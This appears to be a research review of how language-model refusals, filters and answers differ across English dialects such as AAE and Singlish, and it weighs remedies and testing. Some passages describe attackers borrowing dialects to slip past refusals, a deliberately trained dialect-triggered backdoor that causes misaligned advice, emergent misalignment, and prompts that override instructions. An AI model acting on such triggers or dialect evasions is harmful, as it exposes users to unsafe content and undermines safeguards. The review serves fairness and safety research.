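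Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal by different directions, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal. A dialect could affect either step, and measuring both directions for the same matched pairs would show which one it affects.

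Different kinds of refusal may also respond differently to dialect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests the model cannot fulfil and requests with missing information. Most pairs of directions had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse more in general, with a similar rise in false refusals. But removing the direction for harmful requests left many of the other refusals in place, at rates of roughly 30% to 50%.

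The soft refusals that Haq and Saldías counted resemble refusals over missing information more than refusals of harmful requests. A dialect could change how often a model asks for clarification without affecting its safety behaviour, and the reverse is also possible.

### Learned associations

A model can only treat dialect speakers differently if it can detect the dialect, and models detect it easily. Yang trained a simple classifier on the activations of nine models just before they answered a reasoning problem. The classifier correctly identified whether the problem was in AAE or SAE at least 99% of the time. The information is therefore available when a model starts its answer, though the model may not use it to decide whether to refuse. If it does, whether it refuses AAE speakers more or less often depends on what it has learned. For example, the negative stereotypes that Hofmann and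 colleagues found might make a model more likely to treat AAE speakers' requests as suspicious and refuse them.

Rana (2025), in *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, tested whether Qwen2.5-14B gives less safe answers to questions in AAE. GPT-5.1 converted a small set of open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, from SAE into AAE. Qwen answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o rated each answer's alignment, roughly how free it was of harmful advice and attitudes. The average ratings were nearly identical for the two dialects.

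Rana then tested a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The medical questions in the training data were in SAE. On most test questions, the model's answers were worse in SAE than in AAE, so the bad behaviour had apparently become partly tied to the dialect of the training data.

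In a third experiment, Rana created the association deliberately by training the model on about 7,000 examples. Half paired AAE questions with bad medical advice, and half paired SAE questions with good advice. Afterwards, the model gave worse-aligned answers in AAE than in SAE on every test question, though three of the questions also produced some misaligned answers in SAE.

The result shows that a dialect can trigger bad behaviour and that the behaviour can spread beyond the topic of the training data, but not that the model learned to recognise AAE as a whole. The published AAE question includes "ASAP", "wanna" and "somethin'", which are common in casual English of all kinds. Language models wrote the AAE in both the training data and the test, so the model may have learned a few markers of their style. A test with casual SAE questions could check this.

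The experiment is even weaker evidence about whether deployed models have such a trigger. In Rana's data, dialect predicted the quality of the advice perfectly, whereas any link in ordinary training data would be much weaker and mixed with many other patterns. Rana also measured alignment, not refusals, so even a clear difference would not show that a model refuses fewer harmful requests in AAE. The ordinary Qwen model is better evidence about deployed models, and it treated the two dialects alike, but the test had so few questions that it could have missed a difference of several points.

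## How protection is divided among speakers

When a model responds differently to a dialect, whatever the reason, the dialect's speakers can be harmed in two ways. One is exclusion, where a model refuses or a filter flags something harmless. The other is exposure, where harmful, hostile or careless content gets through. Haq and Saldías use the similar terms "exclusionary harm" and "exposure harm", and warn that one system can do both to the same people.

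### Two error rates for each group

Exclusion and exposure each have an error rate, which researchers can calculate separately for every group of speakers:

exclusion rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

exposure rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ all harmful requests

For a filter, "flagged" replaces "refused" and "missed" replaces "fulfilled". Exposure also includes hostile or careless answers to harmless requests, for which the rate is the share of answers with that fault.

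A single refusal rate hides both errors. In this invented example, two groups each send 1,000 requests to the same model.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Exclusion rate | 1% | 4% |
| Exposure rate | 9% | 36% |

The model refuses 27 fewer harmful requests from group B and 27 more harmless ones, so total refusals are the same for both groups. But both error rates are four times as high for group B.

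The overall refusal rate can also suggest unfairness where there is none. If h is the share of a group's requests that are harmful, e its exclusion rate and x its exposure rate, the overall refusal rate is h(1 − x) + (1 − h)e. A third group with group A's error rates, but only 50 harmful requests in 1,000, would have an overall refusal rate of 5.5%, about half of group A's, even though the model treats the two groups the same.

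Matched pairs avoid this problem because the share of harmful requests is the same in both varieties. But a study can measure both errors only if it includes both harmful and harmless pairs. Few studies include both, but the audit of image filters by Kim and colleagues does.

### Attackers and speakers are different people

An attacker who borrows a dialect benefits from a high exposure rate and has little reason to care about exclusion, because they can retry a refused request in standard English. Someone who writes in the dialect every day faces both errors. The model may refuse their question about a medicine and give careless instructions when they ask about something that could hurt them. They are also likely to be among the targets of abuse in their dialect that a filter misses.

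Making a model stricter with a dialect that attackers imitate can harm the people who normally speak it. Suppose the company in the invented example learns that attackers imitate group B's dialect, and makes the model stricter with it. The exposure rate falls from 36% to 9%, but the exclusion rate rises from 4% to 10%. For every 1,000 requests, the model now refuses 27 more harmful ones and 54 more harmless ones. The benefit is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the attackers will switch to another wording. Most of the dialect's speakers will not switch, and the model now wrongly refuses them ten times as often as group A.

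GPT-4 invented the "uncommon dialects" in SORRY-Bench, so a company that trained its model to treat such text as suspicious might end up penalising casual spelling and slang that many communities share.

### How speakers rated ChatGPT's answers

The broadest evidence on hostile and careless answers comes from Fleisig and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. In a summary for general readers, they estimate that over a billion people speak varieties like these eight.

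The researchers asked the models to reply to messages that native speakers had written about everyday matters, such as personal news and travel tips. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies to messages in that variety, 879 replies in all, from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Half of the replies each person saw came from GPT-3.5 with no instruction about style. The rest came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an instruction to match the style of the message.

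The first column of figures in the table compares the eight varieties with the two standard varieties. The second shows how the ratings changed when GPT-3.5 imitated the writer, and the third shows how they then changed when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5.

| Quality | GPT-3.5, compared with standard varieties | Change when GPT-3.5 imitates | Further change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% worse | 10% worse | 14% worse |
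| Demeaning content | 25% worse | No significant change | 1% worse |
| Comprehension | 9% worse | 6% worse | 10% better |
| Condescension | 15% worse | No significant change | No significant change |

These percentages are differences between average ratings, not the share of replies that were demeaning or condescending. For example, if the average rating for demeaning content were 2.0 for the standard varieties and 2.5 for the others, the difference would be 25%. It could come from many slightly worse replies or from a few very bad ones.

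Ratings also differed between varieties. Speakers of all eight non-standard varieties found the replies more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did, and Jamaican and Singaporean speakers gave the highest ratings. Replies to AAE were among the least demeaning of the eight, and they were the only ones that didn't show more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked specifically on AAE, though they have no evidence that it did. Speakers of the eight varieties also rated the replies about 10% more respectful than speakers of the standard varieties did, perhaps because standard English sounds respectful.

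The comparison has two weaknesses. The messages were not matched pairs. The Indian and Nigerian texts were letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages and the standard ones were Reddit posts. Each variety also had its own raters, so some of the gap may reflect stricter raters rather than worse replies. Neither problem easily explains the effect of imitation, because the same groups of raters judged replies with and without it.

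The researchers tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to imitate, so the finding that it stereotypes more applies only to imitation. Stereotyping rose by 39% for the standard varieties, much more than for the other eight. GPT-4 therefore treated the varieties more equally, mainly by treating speakers of the standard ones worse.

No published study appears to have repeated these ratings on the models of 2025 and 2026, but newer studies measure related things. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continued real conversations between AAE speakers. Both used less AAE than the speakers did, but nobody rated the continuations for stereotyping or condescension. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgements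 about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than SAE. The models favoured standard Nigerian English over SAE for tenants but not for closer relationships, so prestige seems to matter as well as race. This second study is evidence that dialect bias persists, but it measured the probabilities of words, not what a user would read.

### Auditing a chatbot inside a product

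Many people use language models inside a product, such as a shop's website, where outsiders can test the model only by using it. Harvey and colleagues designed a method for auditing such products. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects questions that its users really ask, converts them into several dialects, sends every version and compares the quality of the answers. The standard for quality depends on the product, because refusing to give an answer is poor service from a shopping assistant but may be good service from a maths tutor.

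Their case study of Amazon's Rufus used 720 prompts based on questions that Amazon had published. They used Multi-VALUE to convert these into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also sent every version in lower case, without punctuation, and with typos. The two kinds of failure they recorded were wrong answers and answers in which Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information.

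Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singlish than to questions in SAE. Requests for clarification and similar responses were more common for Indian English and Singlish. Typos made the problem worse, because Rufus recovered the meaning of a misspelt question less often when it was also in dialect.

Rufus's trouble with questions that leave out "is" explains part of the gap in AAE and Singlish, but not the gap in Indian English, whose speakers do not usually drop the word. In both cases, users are excluded from a service even though no safety rule is involved. Training Rufus on questions without "is" might fix much of the problem for AAE and Singlish, but changing its safety training probably would not.

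The prompts were generated by rules rather than written by speakers, so Harvey and colleagues describe their result as bias against text in AAE rather than against Black Americans. Some of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the SAE ones, which would hide any effect of that dialect.

### The case for identical outcomes

Harvey and colleagues assume that a chatbot should answer equally well whenever two prompts mean the same thing. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applies a similar principle to classifiers, whose output should barely change when one identity term replaces another. For a request in dialect (D) and its match in SAE (S), the rule could be written as:

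|P(refusal of D) − P(refusal of S)| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, such as two percentage points.

This rule is desirable because instructions for fraud are equally dangerous whichever dialect the request is in, and a harmless question deserves an answer in any of them. Researchers can test the rule without knowing anything about the user. If a model follows it, an attacker gains nothing by switching dialects.

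But a model can satisfy the rule by treating speakers equally badly, for example by wrongly refusing 40% of harmless requests in both varieties. GPT-4's imitations moved towards equality in this way, as stereotyping increased most for the speakers who had faced the least of it. Any requirement of equal outcomes therefore also needs limits on the exclusion and exposure rates.

The rule also fails when the two texts differ in meaning. In the 2018 paper's example, replacing "black power" with "white power" can turn a harmless comment into a toxic one. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research often ignores such differences. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. In one of their examples, a shop bans headwear at work. US law generally requires the shop to accommodate an applicant's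 hijab but not a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike gives bad advice.

This objection is weaker for dialect than for identity terms. Most questions in AAE or Singlish have a close equivalent in SAE, and the right answer is the same, so identical outcomes are a sensible aim for ordinary chatbot requests.

### Reclaimed slurs and community norms

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case for that aim. These are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection or pride. A sentence containing one has no matched version in SAE, because a neutral substitute removes the word the filter has to classify. The same sentence can also be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider.

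One answer is to judge such words by the norms of the community that uses them. Its members know the usage best, and they suffer from both errors, since a filter silences them if it blocks the word and exposes them to abuse if it allows the word everywhere.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from the affected communities about 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". The annotators said whether they would want a filter to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with the score from Perspective, the older toxicity detector. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted when they assumed the author was an outsider (an average difference of 0.14) than when they assumed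 the author was Black (0.42), and no post with the word scored below 0.40. For "bitch", the scores were slightly closer when annotators assumed the author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they assumed an outsider (0.22).

However, the annotators often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.21 on whether a use of "bitch" was reclaimed, 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the n-word. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and only six judged the n-word, so the wider community might agree more or less than they did. Still, a company that promised to follow "the community's norm" would have to decide whose judgement to follow when members disagree.

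Newer systems do not solve the problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on the same posts. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, for which the best system scored 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

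Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities. They may be right, but the systems also did worse where the annotators agreed less. If six annotators agree no better than chance, their majority vote is close to random, and even an excellent filter would seem to fail when judged against it. Perspective gave high scores to every post with the n-word, which is stronger evidence of a problem because those scores don't depend on the vote.

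The researchers also tested a more permissive instruction by telling Google's ShieldGemma filter that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. The filter's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the instruction reduced exclusion but raised the risk of exposure. Because the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, the instruction may have helped the filter tell the two apart a little, although Chance and Chang think it did not.

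### Guessing who is speaking

If the right decision depends on who wrote a text, a system might try to infer the author's group from dialect. One objection is that these inferences will often be wrong. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) points out that dialects share many features, so no single feature proves that a person belongs to a group. Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when the group is small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 users speak AAE, and a detector recognises 90% of them but also picks out 5% of the rest. It would identify 90 AAE speakers and 45 other people, so a third of its identifications would be wrong. An attacker could also imitate the dialect to get the more lenient treatment.

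Guessing a user's race or nationality can do harm even when the guess is right. The user did not choose to reveal this information, may not know that the system has inferred it, and cannot easily correct it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that three small models inferred users' gender and race from stereotypical hobbies, food and drinks. For some groups, the inference persisted after the user stated a different identity. These cues were topics, not dialect, but a guess from dialect could be just as hard to correct.

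Many people also don't want a system to adapt to them unasked. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations, such as customer service and email. More of them wanted standard English, or a setting they could change, than wanted the system to detect their dialect and adapt. Automatic detection was more acceptable for completing text messages. The survey asked about the language of the output, not about safety decisions, where a wrong guess could do the user more harm.

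A model can interpret a dialect without guessing who the user is. Recognizing "dawg" as a term of address and "He be running" as describing a habit requires only knowledge of English. In the study by De Timmerman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at spotting five grammatical features of AAE when it reasoned first, and the task did not require it to infer anyone's race. For most requests, this kind of understanding is enough to treat speakers equally.

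A filter cannot reliably judge reclaimed slurs from the text alone, because the same words can be acceptable from one author and abusive from another. Users could state their identity, but an abuser can lie, and Gemma 3 refused users more often when they said they were Black. Without reliable information about the author, a filter has to block some acceptable uses or let some abuse through, and the annotators' disagreement suggests that members of the same community would not all make the same choice.

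## Remedies and what they cost

Developers can train a model on a variety of English, adjust its internal activity while it runs, rewrite the user's text before checking it, or add a filter built for that variety. They can also look for failures before release. Few researchers have tested any of these remedies on refusals in a particular variety, and the fullest test comes from Singapore.

### Safety training in Singlish

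Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, trained SEA-Lion v2.1 to refuse toxic requests in Singlish. The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and it had no specific safety training beforehand. They took comments from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit and inserted each into one of 21 templates, such as an instruction to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. The training set had 25,000 prompts, half containing a harmful comment and half a harmless one. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good example, and SEA-Lion's original reply was the bad example. For harmless prompts, SEA-Lion's reply was the good example.

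The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce the good responses. The other two, known as DPO and KTO, both use a quantity r, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began:

r = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

DPO needs both a good and a bad response to each prompt, and widens the gap between their values of r. KTO needs only single responses labelled good or bad, and raises r for the good ones and lowers it for the bad ones. The harmless prompts had no bad response, so DPO could train only on the harmful prompts, while KTO could use both.

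The table gives results for 12,500 new harmful prompts and 12,500 new harmless ones. The last column comes from TOXIGEN, an English test about minority groups.

| Training | Toxic responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | False refusals | Toxic responses, TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
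| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement. False refusals depended mainly on whether the training included harmless prompts. DPO, which had none, produced a model that refused more than two thirds of harmless Singlish prompts. KTO after SFT produced a false refusal rate of 1.0% when the training included harmless prompts and 30.6% when it didn't. A developer who collects only harmful examples in a dialect could easily end up with a model that refuses most of what speakers of that dialect ask.

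Lim and colleagues got their best result from SFT followed by KTO, which reduced the toxicity rate by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. They describe this as a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the 99% matches the fall in the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

The remaining 8.7% is puzzling because the model refuses 99.6% of harmful prompts. At least 8.3 of the 8.7 points must therefore be responses that count as both refusals and toxic. Some may name the slur they object to, and others may refuse and then say something toxic. The scores came from LionGuard, a classifier built for Singlish. It was a sensible choice because a general filter would probably miss more Singlish insults, but it was trained on the same collection of forum comments, not on chatbot replies. The TOXIGEN result is useful support because a different classifier scored it.

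KTO alone refused less but also produced fewer toxic responses. For at least 18% of harmful prompts, it gave a reply that was neither a refusal nor toxic, and politely continuing a rude conversation may be better than refusing. Which method looks best therefore depends on the measure. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, gives another reason not to rely on refusal rates. Even a model without safety training scored well on them, because it could not write fluent Hausa.

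The false-refusal rate of 1.0% may also be too low. The researchers removed 10 of the 21 templates from the harmless prompts because those templates drew too many toxic replies even with harmless comments. The model therefore saw these ten templates only with harmful comments, and may have learned to refuse them whatever the comment. The test appears to have left out the same ten templates, in which case it could not have detected these false refusals.

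The measured loss in general ability was small, with scores on a set of standard tests falling by an average of 2.9% after SFT and KTO. These tests were not in Singlish, so they don't show whether the model's answers to harmless Singlish questions got worse.

The study shows that safety training in Singlish works, but not that the training had to be in Singlish. SEA-Lion refused few harmful prompts before this training because it had little safety training of any kind. To find out what the Singlish data added, the researchers would have to train a second model on the same requests in standard English and test both models on Singlish prompts.

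Other varieties may lack a comparable collection of text. Developers could use rules or a language model to convert existing training examples into those varieties, but the model being trained might learn the conversion mistakes. They could also vary the sentence forms in ordinary safety training. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that models rely partly on grammatical form when they refuse, and refuse harmful requests more readily when they are phrased as commands. More varied training data substantially reduced this reliance. The study did not test dialects, but if the same holds for dialect grammar, varied data might protect speakers of many varieties at once.

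### Steering a model away from standard English

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a direction to the model's activations. The experiments that made models refuse harmless requests used this method. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses it to reduce a model's preference for Standard American English.

The researchers first measured that preference in six open models. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues into SAE, then had each model label both versions as positive, negative or neutral. To rule out bad translations, they also had Gemini translate the SAE back into AAE. One analysis kept only natural-sounding cases in which the model gave the original and the back-translated AAE the same label. Even in those cases, the SAE version received a different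 label 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

In another test, the models were given the first part of a tweet and chose between an AAE and an SAE continuation. After an AAE opening, four of the six chose SAE more often, led by Phi-3 at 70%. DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time. All six gave the SAE continuations a higher probability. The preference was strongest for sentences with features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". Some of this preference may have little to do with dialect, because the AAE came from casual tweets while a language model wrote the SAE, and models tend to assign high probabilities to text written by other models.

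To find the direction for steering, the researchers subtracted the activations for SAE from those for AAE in 7,000 pairs and averaged the differences. They did this at each layer, or stage of processing. They then disrupted the model's representation of the AAE features, restored it one layer at a time, and selected the four layers where this did most to increase the preference for AAE. While the model runs, each of these layers adds a multiple of its direction v to the activation h:

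h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength, and w gives more weight to the layers that mattered most. The table shows results for 2,000 pairs not used to choose the directions.

| Model | Chose AAE after AAE, before | Chose AAE after AAE, steered | Same sentiment label, before | Same sentiment label, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 74% | 86% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 73% | 77% |
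| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% | 79% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 66.2% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 51% | 65% |

Steering had few measured side effects. After an SAE opening, the steered models chose SAE at most 3 points less often, and their scores on tests of knowledge and maths changed by no more than 2.5 points. In blind comparisons, three AAE speakers on the research team judged the steered reply the better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on matching continuations made the models choose AAE 6 to 12 points more often, about half the increase from steering. When Kondapally and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce dialect bias, some gaps grew.

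The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time in the first test but only 43% before steering in the second. The tests used different samples of tweets, but chance alone would not produce such a large difference.

None of these tests measured refusals, so the effect of steering on safety is unknown. Steering could unintentionally change how often a model refuses if the dialect direction overlaps with the refusal direction, because adding the dialect direction would then move every request by the same amount towards or away from refusal. At that layer, this would act like a change in the refusal threshold and would not make harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones, although later layers could change the outcome. Researchers could check for overlap with little compute before running a full test.

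Steering requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot cannot apply it. It could also be unwelcome if it made a model reply in AAE unasked. In the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, most Black American respondents did not choose automatic adaptation to their dialect.

### Rewriting the request first

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, found that models comply with fewer harmful requests when the requests are first rewritten in neutral English. The requests varied in emotional tone, not dialect, and all of them were harmful, so the study doesn't show how rewriting would affect harmless requests from dialect speakers.

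Mistranslation is one drawback. When Chua and colleagues translated Singlish for their benchmark, they had to guard against models that softened toxic text or misread local slang. Translation may also have softened the AAE tweets in the steering study. A separate sentiment classifier labelled 3,245 of the 17,479 tweets differently after translation into SAE, and about twice as many labels became more positive as became more negative. The classifier may instead be biased against AAE, but if translation does soften text, a filter that receives only the translation could miss a threat. The rewriting model must also choose one meaning for an ambiguous word such as "sabo", and a wrong choice could lead to a needless refusal.

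Rewriting also delays the safety check, because a model has to produce the whole neutral version first. At an assumed speed of 100 words per second, rewriting a 500-word message would take five seconds. The developer pays for this extra model call on every message, although most messages are harmless.

The loss to users is harder to measure. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translating AAE into SAE erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it. A chatbot that receives only the standard English version cannot reply in the user's dialect, and it may miss the disbelief in "He fainted meh?" or the habitual meaning of "He be running".

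A developer could avoid most of this loss by sending the neutral version only to the filter and the original to the chatbot. The filter would then check a text the chatbot never sees, so any mistake in the rewriting would create a gap in the protection. Checking both versions would close some of these gaps, but if a flag on either one is enough to block the message, false alarms can only increase.

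### A filter built for one place

LionGuard is a filter that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed for the mix of languages Singaporeans use online. Building and maintaining a local filter like this takes local knowledge, because some harmful Singlish is almost impossible to recognise without it. For example, one slur for Indian nationals comes from the initials of a trade agreement.

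Foo and Khoo (2024) describe the first version in *LionGuard*. They collected 8.9 million comments from a local forum and Reddit. Because few were unsafe, they took 69,000 comments from threads with controversial topics or offensive words and another 69,000 at random from the rest. Their seven risk categories combined those of existing filters with Singapore's official codes for internet content.

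Three language models labelled the comments, using instructions that explained Singlish slang. A fourth, Llama 2, labelled nearly everything unsafe, so the researchers dropped it. They trained the main classifier only on the 72% of comments where all three agreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the comments that were hardest to judge. Some categories also remained small, with only 82 comments labelled as encouraging self-harm.

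The first LionGuard outperformed general filters by 14% on Singlish. On a 2025 test set, however, a slightly updated version had an F1 score of 53.7, just below the 54.7 of OpenAI's moderation filter. This shows that a local filter needs regular retesting, but it does not prove that the filter's coverage of slang had gone out of date, because the new test used different risk categories. Lim and colleagues used the first version to score their training study.

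*LionGuard 2* is designed to be quick to retrain. An existing embedding model turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and only a small classifier on top of it needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, fine-tuning LlamaGuard 3, a larger model, for the same job took 16 hours on a specialised chip, but it scored 4 points higher on Singlish.

Local text helped the classifier far more than extra English text did. Its average F1 score was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse. The final training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are real comments.

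The developers report that LionGuard 2 outperforms other filters on Singlish, but their tests give it an advantage. RabakBench, for example, uses the same risk categories and the same three labelling models as LionGuard 2's training data. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 there, barely above the 87 that a filter would get by flagging everything. On OpenAI's moderation test, which is in general English, it scored 70.5, behind six of the seven other filters. Local training may therefore have reduced its accuracy elsewhere, although differences in how the filters define harm also affect the scores. LionGuard 2 handled typos well. Random spelling, punctuation and letter-case errors lowered its Singlish score by only 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for OpenAI's filter.

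LionGuard 2 also depends on an embedding model from OpenAI, and if OpenAI changes that model, GovTech Singapore may have to retrain and retest the classifier. GovTech's *LionGuard* page now offers two alternatives. One uses a Google embedding service, and the other is a lighter version that runs on a model users can download, so an organisation can check messages without sending them to an outside company. GovTech also logs anonymised text that people enter on the page, to improve later versions, and runs a managed service for public agencies.

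This approach may be harder to copy for AAE. Singapore has a government agency clearly responsible for local services, and those services can run LionGuard on every message. AAE speakers use the same products as everyone else, so a company would have to run an AAE filter on all messages, including those in other varieties, or guess which users speak AAE.

### Testing before release

Developers need to know where their models fail to choose sensibly among these remedies. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The exercise treated English as one language, so its results don't compare varieties of English, but developers could use much of its method to do so.

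The full set had 699 prompts, both harmful and innocent, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. People and machines translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. A language model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators judged the same responses using a shared guide.

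On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The human checks were necessary because the model judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

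Local knowledge also affected what counted as harmful. One intellectual property prompt involved a poem by T. S. Eliot, but the Cantonese evaluation applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. A test of Singlish or Nigerian English would therefore need speakers who know the local law and customs as well as the grammar.

The exercise's results come from one run per language, and many languages had few annotators. A test of English varieties should avoid both weaknesses, but repeated runs quickly become expensive. Putting 699 prompts into five varieties and running each three times would produce 10,485 responses per model, not counting any standard English controls. Human annotators could check a sample from each variety, with extra attention to pairs where the judge's verdict differs between the two versions.

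Developers could publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Their headline safety claims are currently general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic says the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

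Overall improvements like these can hide a serious problem in one variety. Suppose 2% of harmless test prompts are in AAE, and a model wrongly refuses 10% of them but only 1% of the rest. Its overall rate of false refusals would be 1.18%, barely above the rate for the other prompts. To show the difference, a system card would have to give the rates of false refusals and harmful answers for each variety, along with the number of prompts tested in each.
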